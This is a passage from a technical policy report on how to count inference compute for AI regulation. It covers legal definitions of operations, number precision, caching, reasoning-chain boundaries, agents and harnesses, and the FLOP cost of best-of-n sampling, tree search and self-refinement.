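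The error in this case comes from U, which is hard to measure correctly. Common monitoring software reports "GPU utilisation" as the share of time in which the chip was running any program at all, so a chip that spends all day waiting for memory can score close to 100%. Researchers use a stricter figure, model FLOP utilisation, which compares the speed at which the system processes tokens with the highest speed that the model's design and the chip would allow. But calculating this figure requires the FLOP per token, which comes from the architecture-based calculation. Putting it into the hardware formula therefore gives the same number as that calculation and can't serve as an independent check. An independent hardware count would need a record of the operations that the chip carried out.

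### Legal definitions of an operation

The EU AI Act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", according to the European Commission's *Article 3*. The laws of California and New York refer to "integer or floating-point operations". The difference rarely matters for training, since developers mostly train in floating point. But operators often convert a finished model to 8-bit integers, which take up less memory and which chips can multiply faster.

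Suppose a provider serves gpt-oss-120b with all weight multiplications in 8-bit integers and attention in floating point. If a future inference threshold used the American wording, the last token of the worked answer would still count for 1.68 × 10^10 operations. Under a literal reading of the European wording, only attention would count, at 0.65 × 10^10. For a token at the end of the question, attention is a much smaller share of the total, 0.03 × 10^10 out of 1.06 × 10^10. Converting the integer results back to floating point adds almost nothing, because a result that combines 2,880 inputs takes 5,760 integer operations and only one or two conversions.

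A regulator could contest the literal reading. Article 3 describes a floating-point number as "an integer of fixed precision scaled by an integer exponent of a fixed base". In some integer formats, a block of numbers shares a scaling factor that is a power of two, and each number in the block arguably fits that description. The argument fails for formats whose scaling factors aren't powers of a fixed base. It would be odd if the legal count of a model's operations depended on the choice of scaling factor, which users would probably never notice.

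The guidelines don't make clear whether integer operations count the same as floating-point ones. They tell providers to count all operations equally "independently of floating-point precision", which covers 8-bit and 16-bit floating-point numbers but doesn't mention integers. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, recommends in its *Issue Brief* that integer and floating-point operations be counted the same. Legislators who want that result would do best to copy the American wording.

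The word "assignment" in Article 3 causes a different problem. In computing, an assignment stores a value under a name or at a place in memory. If a program stores the result of each multiplication and each addition, every weight accounts for two arithmetic operations and two assignments, and gpt-oss-120b needs 2.05 × 10^10 operations per token for its weights instead of 1.03 × 10^10. Many chips perform the multiplication and the addition as one instruction and store only the final result, which would make the total 1.54 × 10^10. Copying old keys and values within memory would also count, although it involves no arithmetic. The Commission's own formulas and all the other counts described so far ignore assignments. A rule for inference should leave out the word "assignment".

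### Four bits and sixteen

Numbers with fewer bits are less precise but faster to process. Erben and colleagues note that each halving of the bits typically lets the same chip perform twice as many operations per second. Counting all operations alike therefore gives a higher total for an hour of 8-bit work than for an hour of 16-bit work on the same machine.

The Commission, the Frontier Model Forum and Erben and colleagues all favour counting every operation equally, arguing that capability depends mainly on the number of operations. Erben and colleagues report that a model trained in 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. This is decent evidence for counting operations equally towards a training threshold, but it doesn't show that a 4-bit operation contributes as much as a 16-bit one when a model is answering questions.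 How much quality a model loses at 4 bits depends on the model and on how the developer prepared it.

US export controls on chips take the opposite approach. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the criteria for advanced chips with simpler ones, and the current rules rate a chip by its "total processing performance", or TPP:

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

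An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and twice as many at 8 bits, according to Erben and colleagues. Its TPP is about 16,000 in both cases because the weighting by bit length cancels out the gain in speed. A manufacturer therefore can't change a chip's rating by quoting its performance in a different format. The January 2026 rule allows case-by-case review of exports to China for certain chips with a TPP below 21,000, if their memory is also slow enough.

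An inference count could use the same weighting. If a 16-bit operation counts as one, a 4-bit operation counts as a quarter. The weights of gpt-oss-120b then need 1.03 × 10^10 weighted operations per token if the operations are 16-bit, or 0.26 × 10^10 if they are 4-bit. This weighting would suit an inspector who wants to know how much of a data centre's capacity a task used. It would be a bad choice for a threshold meant to catch dangerous capability, because an operator could cut the reported figure by three-quarters by converting the model from 16 bits to 4, even if its answers stayed nearly as good.

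A weighted count would also have to define the bit length of an operation. Many chips store weights in 4 bits but unpack them to 16 bits before multiplying, so the operation would count four times as much if its length were based on the arithmetic instead of the storage.

BitNet is an extreme case, a design in which most weights take only one bit. Erben and colleagues suggest that the usual coefficient of 6 operations per parameter and training token could fall to as little as 0.16 for such models. They divide 6 by 38.3, the ratio of the energy used by ordinary multiplication and addition to the energy used by BitNet's operations. The result therefore reflects energy use, not the number of operations. A weight of +1 or −1 makes the multiplication unnecessary, but the addition remains, so a plain count for the forward pass would fall from 2 operations per weight to about 1. The suggestion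 also fits poorly with the rule in their annex that operations count equally whatever their precision.

Until 2006, US export rules rated computers by a formula that took operations on short numbers into account. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that this formula failed to separate ordinary commercial systems from the specialised machines that mattered more for national security. The 2006 formula counted only floating-point results of 64 bits or more. That made sense for the supercomputers of the time, but modern language models use almost no 64-bit arithmetic, so such a rule would count almost none of their inference compute.

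### Operations that don't affect the answer

One way operators use the arithmetic capacity that generation leaves idle is speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one forward pass. If the small model drafts four tokens, the large model processes five positions, made up of the last confirmed token and the four drafts. It predicts the next token at each position, and these predictions are used to check the drafts. If it accepts the first two drafts and rejects the third, it replaces the third with its own token and discards the fourth. The large model has then processed five positions to produce three finished tokens.

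With gpt-oss-120b as the large model, and leaving attention aside, processing five positions takes 5.1 × 10^10 FLOP, against 3.1 × 10^10 for generating three tokens one at a time. A draft model with half a billion active parameters would add 0.4 × 10^10 for its four tokens. Each finished token therefore takes about 1.8 times as much arithmetic as usual, but it arrives sooner because the large model runs once instead of three times.

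With the standard acceptance rule, speculative decoding doesn't change the quality of the output, because the large model is as likely to write any given text as it would be without the drafts. By contrast, when a method generates several complete answers and keeps the best, the discarded work improves the result. Counting all the operations performed would rate the faster service as 80% more compute-intensive, although users gain only speed. The surplus also varies with the text. If the large model accepts all four drafted tokens, its own prediction at the last position provides a fifth, and none of its work is wasted.

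Padding is a simpler kind of surplus. Some software can process requests together only if they have the same length, so it fills the shorter ones with meaningless tokens. If it pads a 200-token question to match one of 1,000 tokens, 800 of the 2,000 tokens are padding, and 40% of the chip's work goes to processing them. Better software packs requests of different lengths together and avoids most of this padding.

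Some multiplications involve weights that are zero, so they contribute nothing to the result. In one scheme from Nvidia, half the weights in every small group are zero, and suitable chips skip them. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the operations with non-zero weights, which halves the total for the layers that use the scheme. A chip without this feature performs all the multiplications for the same model, including those by zero. The choice of peak speed also affects estimates from the hardware formula, because the peak for these sparse matrices is higher than the ordinary peak, and using the wrong one distorts the result.

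Finally, a computer may calculate the same thing twice. In training, developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and recompute them later. The guidelines let providers exclude this recomputation, and the Frontier Model Forum explains that the extra operations save memory but don't make the model more capable. The same can happen in inference when a server runs short of memory and deletes the stored keys and values of a request still in progress. If this happened halfway through the worked case, at 11,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b would have to process all of that text again before continuing. The repeat would take about 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP, or 40% of what the whole request takes without interruption, and the user would see only a delay. By the Forum's reasoning about training, these repeated operations should not count.

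### Prompt caching

The largest differences between providers may come from work they avoid. A chatbot conversation or a long automated task usually consists of many separate calls to the model. Each call includes all the earlier text, because the model retains nothing between calls. With prompt caching, the provider keeps the keys and values from the previous call and processes only the new tokens.

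If ten successive calls each add 2,000 tokens, a model without a cache processes 2,000 tokens in the first call, 4,000 in the second and 20,000 in the tenth, for a total of 110,000. A cache reduces the total to 20,000, because each call then processes only the 2,000 tokens it adds. For k calls that each add the same number of tokens, the model processes (k + 1)/2 times as many tokens without a cache as with one. The factor is 5.5 for ten calls and 50.5 for a hundred.

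The saving in FLOP is a little smaller, because new tokens must still attend to the stored ones. For gpt-oss-120b, the ten calls take about 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP without a cache and 2.7 × 10^14 with one, a factor of 5.1, even though the model, text and answers are the same.

Whether the cache is still available depends on factors unrelated to the model. Providers delete stored keys and values after a while to free up memory, so a user who takes a long break may trigger full reprocessing that a quicker reply would have avoided. Different users can also share a cache. If 1,000 requests begin with the same 10,000 tokens of instructions, a provider can process those tokens once. Someone counting compute could assign all 10,000 tokens to the first request, ten to each request, or 10,000 to each as if there were no cache. Only the last method gives every user a figure that doesn't depend on other users,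 but it overcounts the tokens processed by almost ten million.

### Operations performed or operations required

A rule could count all the operations that the chips performed, including rejected drafts, padding and repeated work. This is hard to game because the chips have to do the arithmetic whatever a provider calls a step, and whether or not the step leaves any text behind. Erben and colleagues prefer hardware-based measurement for regulating training partly because it works for any technique and doesn't require companies to reveal how their models work.

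The main objection is that the result depends on the provider as much as the model. The same open model, answering the same questions, could fall on either side of a threshold depending on the cache and the drafting method, and an inefficient host would look more dangerous than an efficient one. Measurement is also difficult in practice. Erben and colleagues point out that current tools can't separate the utilisation of several processes on one chip. Serving software also mixes many users' tokens in the same forward pass, so a hardware total would still need a formula to divide it among requests. Work sent to another company's model would not appear in the provider's hardware records. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that many existing tools estimate compute rather than measure it.

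The alternative is to count the operations that the model requires. One workable definition would count each position in the text once, include attention to everything before it, treat all number formats alike, and ignore drafts, padding and repeats. Two providers running the same model on the same text would report the same number, and anyone who knows the design and the token counts could calculate it, even before the model runs. This is a more sensible basis for a capability threshold because it leaves out differences that don't affect the answer.

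Counting only the required operations depends on what the provider discloses, and companies often treat their models' designs as trade secrets. Someone also has to decide which operations are required, which gives providers a reason to describe useful work as overhead. In speculative decoding, the drafts are clearly overhead because they don't change what the large model would write. The distinction is less clear for a looped model that runs its layers four times on difficult tokens and twice on easy ones. The extra passes produce no additional text, so a provider could present them as an internal detail of its serving software, but they should count because they help the model reach a better answer.

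## Where one reasoning chain begins and ends

A rule for counting inference compute must specify which tokens to add together, as well as which operations count for each token. In the simplest case, a user asks one question, and the model writes its reasoning in one uninterrupted run and then the answer. A sensible count runs from the first token of the question to the last token of the answer. Strictly, the reasoning chain is only the text between the question and the answer, but the model has to read the question before it can reason, and the reasoning is of no use to the user without an answer.

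In the worked case, gpt-oss-120b processes 1,000 + 20,000 + 1,000 = 22,000 tokens. With 5.1 billion active parameters, that takes 2 × 5.1 × 10^9 × 22,000 FLOP, or about 2.2 × 10^14, excluding attention. (OpenAI's more precise figure of 5.13 billion gives 2.3 × 10^14.) Counting only the answer's 1,000 tokens gives 1.0 × 10^13, which is too low by a factor of 22. Including attention raises the two totals to 3.0 × 10^14 and 1.7 × 10^13. The factor falls to 18 because the answer comes last, when the context is longest.

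### Tokens that the user never sees

Counting only the visible text would miss the reasoning tokens that some providers hide. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, the company doesn't show raw reasoning tokens but bills them as output and reports their number. In the guide's sample record, a response has 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning, so the user sees 162. Developers can ask for a summary of the reasoning, but counting the summary's tokens wouldn't give the number of reasoning tokens.

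A model's visible answer can stay about the same length while its hidden reasoning grows. *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol generated an average of 520 tokens per question at its low reasoning setting and 3,330 at its high setting. Excluding reasoning, the averages were 49 and 43 tokens. A count of visible text would therefore have shown a slight decrease, while total tokens rose more than sixfold.

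A FLOP count doesn't need to separate reasoning tokens from answer tokens, since both take the same arithmetic per token. This helps because not all logs separate them. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected the logs of 43 developers who used two coding assistants, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Codex's logs listed reasoning tokens separately, and these made up 41% of its output. Claude Code's logs gave only the total number of output tokens, which is enough for the FLOP count if an auditor can trust it.

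### Why the length varies

Unlike a model's parameter count, the length of its reasoning chains varies, first of all with the question. *OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) measured output on 200 questions in mathematics, coding and science. GPT-5.5 at medium effort averaged 1,739 tokens on coding and 6,723 on mathematics, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 7,187 and 41,964. Token use differed even more between models of similar accuracy. DeepSeek-V4-Flash at its maximum setting used 26 times as many tokens as GPT-5.4 at medium effort, and both got about 82% of the questions right. Du and colleagues chose the questions because token use on them varied widely, so a random set would probably show smaller gaps.

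Harder questions often lead to longer chains. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that gpt-oss-120b wrote more tokens for sums that require carrying a digit than for sums that don't, at every effort setting. But on very hard problems the relationship can reverse, so a short chain is weak evidence that a question was easy. In *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro's failed attempts averaged 79,100 tokens at the easiest level and 54,800 at the hardest, perhaps because the model gave up on each line of reasoning sooner.

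The user or developer can also change the length of a reasoning chain through an effort setting. For gpt-oss-120b, this is a line in the model's standing instructions, such as "Reasoning: low". According to OpenAI, changing the setting from low to high raised the model's accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 50.4% to 92.5%, with the same weights and no tools. The smaller gpt-oss-20b wrote more than 20,000 reasoning tokens per AIME problem on average, so the chain in the worked case is long but realistic.

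| Model and test | Effort setting | Mean output tokens | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, CaveBench | low | 520 | 59.5% |
| | medium | 1,266 | 67.0% |
| | high | 3,330 | 73.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, CaveBench | low | 1,841 | 14.0% |
| | medium | 5,345 | 20.5% |
| | high | 5,870 | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.5, OckBench | medium | 4,692 | 86.0% |
| | xhigh | 13,271 | 90.0% |

The names of reasoning-effort settings don't correspond to fixed numbers of tokens. In *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 1,076 reasoning tokens at "max" and GPT-5.2 averaged 7,611 at "xhigh" on the same language task. If a rule required evaluators to test every model at its highest setting, some models would use about seven times as many reasoning tokens as others.

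Providers and developers also set limits. OpenRouter's *Reasoning tokens*, the documentation of a service that gives access to many companies' models, describes setting either an effort label or a maximum number of reasoning tokens. OpenAI lets developers cap the total number of reasoning and answer tokens. If a developer capped the worked case at 15,000 output tokens, the model would stop in the middle of its reasoning. It would have processed 16,000 tokens, using about 1.6 × 10^14 FLOP, and the user would see no answer.

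### Mean, percentile or maximum

Since one model can produce chains of very different lengths, a rule has to specify which length it regulates. The mean is the easiest to obtain, but few requests are close to it. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) describes request lengths as clustered around a modest median, with a long tail of much longer ones. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, the median number of model calls after the first was 1, the mean was 7.8, and the 99th percentile (the value that 99% of requests don't exceed) was 86.

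Both the mean and the percentile depend on who else uses the model. Suppose a provider of gpt-oss-120b handles 1,000 requests, of which 950 take 1,000 tokens each and 50 take 22,000 each, like the worked case. The mean is 2,050 tokens and the 99th percentile is 22,000. The provider then opens a free chatbot with the same model and receives another 9,000 requests of 1,000 tokens each. The mean falls to 1,105 and the 99th percentile to 1,000, although 50 requests still take 22,000 tokens each. A provider could lower its figures this way without intending to.

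The permitted maximum doesn't change with traffic. gpt-oss-120b has a maximum context of 131,072 tokens, and filling it takes about 3.9 × 10^15 FLOP, including attention. That is 13 times the compute of the worked case for six times as many tokens. Caparelli Piochi proposes in *The Inference Gap* that providers declare the largest reasoning budget anyone can configure for one call, and that evaluators test for dangerous capabilities at that budget. For open models, whose users set their own limits, the developer would disclose the figure in the model's documentation.

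A maximum overstates most users' token use, and the extra tokens may not help anyone. In CaveBench, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote 10% more at high effort than at medium and got far fewer sequences right. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) plots benchmark scores against tokens for models from several years. In most half-year periods, the highest score did not come from the largest token use. Still, the maximum is the best of the three figures for a capability rule, which has to cover determined users. A provider who thinks it unfairly high can lower the limit. The mean is better for energy reporting, since multiplying it by the number of requests gives the total.

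A more serious weakness of a maximum per call is that it doesn't limit the total compute for a problem if software can split the work across many calls, as much current software does.

### Tool calls and summaries

An agent is a model that software runs in a loop. The model calls a tool, such as a web search or a program, the software adds the result to the context, and the model continues. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b to make these calls in the middle of its reasoning.

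In the worked case, the model might pause nine times to search the web, which would split the request into ten model calls. If each search returns 500 tokens, each call writes 2,000 reasoning tokens, and the last call also writes the answer, no call generates more than 3,000 tokens. The model processes 26,500 distinct tokens, made up of the original 22,000 and 4,500 from the searches. Adding up the inputs and outputs in the ten records gives 143,500, because every call includes all the earlier text. The 26,500 figure is the better basis because it counts each token once.

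Real agents differ even more from the simple chain. The median call in the logs of Zhu and colleagues drew on about 119,000 stored tokens, read 875 new ones and wrote 214. Looking only at the output of single calls would therefore make coding agents appear to do hardly any reasoning.

A tool call shouldn't end the chain, because the model continues its earlier reasoning after the call. OpenAI's guide advises developers to pass that reasoning back to the model together with the tool's result. The user's next message used to be a clearer boundary. For gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tells developers to delete the reasoning from earlier turns, so a follow-up question starts from the visible conversation alone. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that GPT-5.6 can keep its reasoning from one turn to the next, so a new message to such a model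 doesn't necessarily start a new chain.

Long tasks can also outgrow the context window. Many agents then use context compaction, in which a model summarises the work so far and continues from the summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes this for Codex and reports that most popular agents share its basic design. If compaction ended the chain, the count would restart at nearly zero in the middle of a task. In the sessions Zhu and colleagues studied, 9.7% had at least one compaction, and about 86% of compactions happened while the agent was working without new input from the user.

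In a Microsoft study of 13.5 million sessions with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, only 7.8% of sessions included a compaction, but those sessions accounted for 44.2% of all input tokens (summarised in Vaughan, 2026, *87% Agent, 13% Human*). A count that restarted at each compaction would therefore be wrong for the tasks that use the most compute.

Compaction itself changes the total very little. If gpt-oss-120b stopped halfway through the worked case, at 11,000 tokens, and wrote a 1,000-token summary, it would read that summary in a fresh context and process the remaining 11,000 tokens. It would process 24,000 tokens overall instead of 22,000, so the computation with the weights would rise by 9%. The attention term would fall by about 40%, because neither context would exceed 12,000 tokens. The total would be 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP, about 3% less than without the summary.

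### Sub-agents and notes

An agent can also delegate part of a task to sub-agents, which are separate runs of the same model or another one, each with its own context. *Codified Context* (2026) reports that in one coding project, 2,801 human prompts led to 1,197 agent invocations and 16,522 turns that agents took without human input.

A log of the main agent may include only what it sends and receives. Suppose the main agent reads the 1,000-token question, writes a 1,000-token brief for each of four sub-agents, reads their four 500-token reports and writes the 1,000-token answer, for a total of 8,000 tokens. Each sub-agent reads its brief, reasons for 5,000 tokens and writes its report, which adds 26,000 tokens across the four. The main agent's log would cover less than a quarter of the 34,000 tokens. If the models differ, the calculation must also use each model's number of active parameters.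 With gpt-oss-20b as the main agent and gpt-oss-120b as the sub-agents, computation with the weights takes 0.6 × 10^14 FLOP for the main agent and 2.7 × 10^14 for the four sub-agents together.

Software could divide a chain without a main agent, by replacing the 20,000 tokens of reasoning with ten chains of 2,000. Each chain would read the question and 500 tokens of notes from the previous chain, then write 500 tokens of notes for the next. The first chain would have no notes to read, and the last would write the answer instead of notes.

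| | One long chain | Ten chains with notes |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Tokens processed in total | 22,000 | 40,000 |
| Tokens in the longest chain | 22,000 | 4,500 |
| FLOP, with attention | 3.0 × 10^14 | 4.4 × 10^14 |

The ten short chains take almost 50% more arithmetic than the long one, though caching the question would remove part of the difference. Yet a limit of 10,000 tokens per chain would stop the long chain and allow all ten short ones. The short chains may not solve the problem as well, because the notes may leave out something that a later chain needs.

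### One model in two harnesses

A benchmark result from September 2026 gives some idea of how much this can matter. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games that a player must learn without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports on the model in two harnesses, the software that passes information between a model and its task. In the Standard harness, the model selects which notes to carry forward through the game. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

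Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, but the two runs used different effort settings. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness at a cost of $26,098, and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter harness at a cost of $17,332. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

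Astra got better results with the adapter, and it used 49% fewer tokens across the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that it solved in both harnesses. That comparison leaves out the games it solved in only one harness, and converting tokens or dollars into FLOP requires knowing the model's design. In an earlier OpenAI experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games also rose, from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI attributes much of the difference to the original harness discarding the model's reasoning, which forced the model to work out the game again before every move. But the experiment also switched from deleting the oldest messages to summarising them, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

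OpenAI has an interest in settings that make its models look good, but ARC Prize ran its own tests of Astra and labels the two conditions separately. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions and the Provider Adapter to measure what a model can do with its developer's own software. A regulator concerned with dangerous capability would care more about the Provider Adapter results, because users can get that software too. Comparing scores across the two conditions is misleading. TNW acknowledges that its launch coverage did this when it set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

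A declaration of inference compute should therefore identify the model, the effort setting and the harness, including what the harness keeps between calls and which tools it offers. A threshold based only on tokens used per game would make Astra appear more powerful in the harness where it did worse.

A count of model tokens also leaves out ordinary software that the model runs as a tool. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could run code. Astra wrote its own search algorithms and planners for the games, so some of the search ran outside the model. It would be reasonable to exclude such programs from inference compute, but a tool that runs another language model should count as a sub-agent.

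### Choosing a unit

The boundary cases suggest five possible units. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) gives workable definitions of three of them, based on records of 121 million model calls at Microsoft. A model call is one inference request to a model. A turn, called a user request here, is one message from the user and the application's complete response. A session is the sequence of calls that share a session identifier.

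| Unit | What it captures | What it misses | Effect of splitting or merging work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | The arithmetic of one step | How many steps go into a result | None on the figure per token, apart from attention |
| Model call | One uninterrupted run of the model | Other calls on the same problem | Ten calls instead of one can cut the figure to a tenth |
| User request | Tool use, summaries and linked sub-agents | Follow-up messages on the same problem | Repeated "continue" messages lower it; a batch of questions in one message raises it |
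| Completed task | All work towards one result, including retries | Work with no clear end | Little, if the records link all the parts |
| Session | Follow-ups and corrections | Work continued in another session | A new session resets it; an old one accumulates unrelated tasks |

Compute is still best calculated per token, but a limit on compute per token would not restrict how long a model reasons. Model calls are easy to log, and for a simple chatbot the number of calls is fairly close to the number of user requests. In Arya and colleagues' records, a user request took an average of 2.49 calls in Microsoft's ordinary enterprise chat and 9.38 in its Deep Research agent.

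Using fewer tokens per call can mean using more per task. GitHub tried a program that shortens tool output before the model reads it. GitHub reports in *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* that the agent sometimes missed a detail, reread files or reran commands, and used more tokens to finish. GitHub concluded that tokens per tool call was the wrong thing to minimise.

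Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, found a similar problem with effort settings. On programming tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, the average cost per task rose from $0.27 to $1.24 with more effort. The number of calls per task nearly doubled, from 14.7 to 28.4, so the cost per call rose only about 2.3 times while the cost per task rose about 4.5 times. With reasoning switched off, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna made 21.5 calls per task, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much. Each agent attempted each task only once per setting, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but a per-call figure clearly can't replace a per-task one.

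Sessions have the opposite problem, because they often combine several tasks. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the median session contained one request, but the mean was 9.2 and the 99th percentile was 137. Two developers who did identical work could report very different totals per session if one opened a new session for each task and the other kept one open all week.

For testing a model's capabilities, the completed task is the best unit. An evaluator decides where the task starts and what counts as success, and can include every call, sub-agent, retry and parallel attempt, plus the models that score the parallel attempts. In ordinary use, the provider usually doesn't know when a user considers a task finished. The most practical substitute is the user request, as long as the rule also joins requests when the software automatically carries notes, summaries or hidden reasoning from one to the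 next. The ten short chains would then count as one unit of 40,000 tokens, so dividing the work would no longer keep it below a limit of 10,000.

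## Repeated sampling, best-of-n selection and self-refinement

One user request can involve many reasoning chains. A system may generate sixteen answers and return only the best, or write a draft and revise it several times. The user sees one answer either way, but the compute used depends on the number of attempts, whether another model scores them, and how much text the models reread.

### Independent samples and a majority vote

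The simplest method, known as self-consistency, has three steps:

1. The model reads the question, and the software keeps the resulting keys and values.
2. Starting from there, the model writes n separate chains, each with its own answer. The chains differ because the software picks tokens partly at random.
3. A short program counts the answers and returns the most common one.

If the question has P tokens and each chain has G tokens including its answer, then

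FLOP ≈ 2N × (P + n × G)

Sixteen samples of the worked case take 1,000 + 16 × 21,000 = 337,000 tokens, or about 3.4 × 10^15 FLOP. If the model processes the question again for each sample, the total rises to 352,000 tokens and 3.6 × 10^15 FLOP. Attention adds about 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP in both cases, and counting the votes adds almost nothing.

Separate chains take less compute than one long chain with the same total number of tokens, because they don't attend to each other. Four samples of the worked case generate 84,000 tokens in total and take 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP, including attention. A single chain of 84,000 tokens would take 1.9 × 10^15 FLOP.

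Voting only works if answers are easy to compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. It also reinforces whatever the model tends to answer, right or wrong. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) explains this with a simple probability model. If a question has two possible answers and the model gets it right 60% of the time, a vote over 15 samples is right 79% of the time, but if the model is right only 40% of the time, the same vote is right 21% of the time. In the paper's experiments, accuracy likewise fell with more samples on questions where the most common answer was wrong.

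The gains from voting level off as the number of samples grows. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) found in *When To Solve, When To Verify* that voting on competition mathematics stopped improving at around 128 samples. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had reported a similar plateau in *Large Language Monkeys*.

### Best-of-n with a reward model

Best-of-n selects an answer by score instead of by vote. The model writes n answers, a reward model reads each one with the question and rates it, and the software returns the highest-rated one. This method can select a correct answer that appears only once. If a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, at least one of 16 independent attempts succeeds 56% of the time, but the user benefits only if the reward model gives a correct answer the highest rating. Ord notes that extra inference helps most when people can check solutions objectively,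 as in some kinds of mathematics and programming.

The cost has two parts:

FLOP ≈ 2N × (P + n × G) + 2R × n × (P + X)

Here R is the number of active parameters in the reward model, and X is the number of tokens it processes for each candidate. With a reward model the size of gpt-oss-120b, the choice of X changes the compute by more than a factor of ten. Processing all 16 chains in full takes 16 × 22,000 = 352,000 tokens and 3.6 × 10^15 FLOP, slightly more than generating them. Processing only the question and the final answers takes 32,000 tokens and 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP.

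| What the count includes | Tokens | FLOP, without attention | Multiple of one chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the chain behind the chosen answer | 22,000 | 2.2 × 10^14 | 1 |
| All 16 chains | 337,000 | 3.4 × 10^15 | 15 |
| All 16 chains, scored on final answers | 369,000 | 3.8 × 10^15 | 17 |
| All 16 chains, scored in full | 689,000 | 7.0 × 10^15 | 31 |

The compute used for scoring also depends on active parameters, not total size. A reward model with 8 billion parameters, all active, would use 5.6 × 10^15 FLOP to read the 16 full chains, over 60% more than gpt-oss-120b uses to write them.

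Some reward models write out an argument before they give a verdict, and may do so several times for each answer. If the software caches the text under review, V arguments of W tokens each raise the scoring cost to

2R × n × (P + X + V × W)

With eight arguments of 2,000 tokens for each full chain, scoring takes 6.2 × 10^15 FLOP, nearly twice as much as generation.

### The fifteen discarded answers

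A rule about capability should count the compute used to generate and score all sixteen answers, because the reward model can't pick the best of them until the system has written them all. A provider might argue that only the returned answer should count, since the user never receives the other fifteen. In the example with a 5% success rate, counting only that answer would attribute a 56% chance of success to the compute of a single attempt.

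Some duplicate answers save time without improving the result, like the drafts in speculative decoding, and shouldn't count. For example, a provider might send a request to two servers and return whichever reply arrives first. If a program instead compares the two replies and picks the better one, both should count.

If the user sees all sixteen answers and chooses one, the user replaces the reward model, and all sixteen chains still count toward inference compute. A developer might also keep the answers as training data, in which case the compute used to generate them also contributes to making a model.

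The count should include only the tokens that the system processed, which may be fewer than the settings suggest. In a vote among 16 samples, the result is certain once nine agree, so the software can stop there. If it cancels the other seven chains halfway through, their output counts only up to that point.

### Search guided by step scores

Best-of-n spends a full chain on every attempt, even if the attempt goes wrong early. Search methods score the reasoning while it is still in progress:

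1. The model writes several candidates for the next step.
2. A scoring model rates each partial solution.
3. The software keeps the most promising ones and drops the rest.
4. The model continues from those, until one of them reaches an answer.

With m candidates at each of d levels, s tokens per step and a final answer of A tokens, generation takes

FLOP ≈ 2N × (P + m × d × s + A)

The cost of scoring depends on caching. A scorer that keeps its keys and values reads each new step once, so it processes about P + m × d × s tokens. A scorer that starts from the beginning each time takes

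FLOP ≈ 2R × m × (d × P + s × d × (d + 1)/2)

Suppose gpt-oss-120b divides its 20,000 reasoning tokens into 20 steps of 1,000 and writes 16 candidates for each step. Only 20 of the 320 candidates end up in the final chain, but generating them all takes 322,000 tokens, or 3.3 × 10^15 FLOP, about the same as best-of-16. A scorer of equal size takes another 3.3 × 10^15 FLOP with a cache. Without a cache, the scorer processes 3.7 million tokens and takes 3.8 × 10^16 FLOP, more than eleven times as much as generation.

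Wang and colleagues tested a method of this type, Tree-of-Thoughts, on 100 puzzles that require combining four numbers to make 24. With GPT-4 as both the proposer of steps and the evaluator, it solved 76% of them for $159.87. With the much cheaper GPT-3.5 as the evaluator, it solved 72% for $33.53. If the proposer used about the same number of tokens in both runs, evaluation accounted for at least 79% of the more expensive run's cost, which a record of only the proposer's tokens would have missed.

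The evaluator still mattered, as accuracy dropped steeply when Wang and colleagues replaced it with random choices. Using a cheaper model as the proposer was worse than using one as the evaluator, and GPT-3.5 as proposer with GPT-4 as evaluator solved only 38%.

### Self-refinement

In self-refinement, the model writes a draft, criticises it and writes a new version, and may repeat this many times. Each round normally rereads the question, the earlier drafts and the criticism. If the draft with its reasoning has G tokens and each of r rounds adds A tokens of criticism and revision, the model processes

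- P + G + r × A tokens with a cache
- (r + 1) × (P + G) + A × r × (r + 1)/2 tokens without a cache

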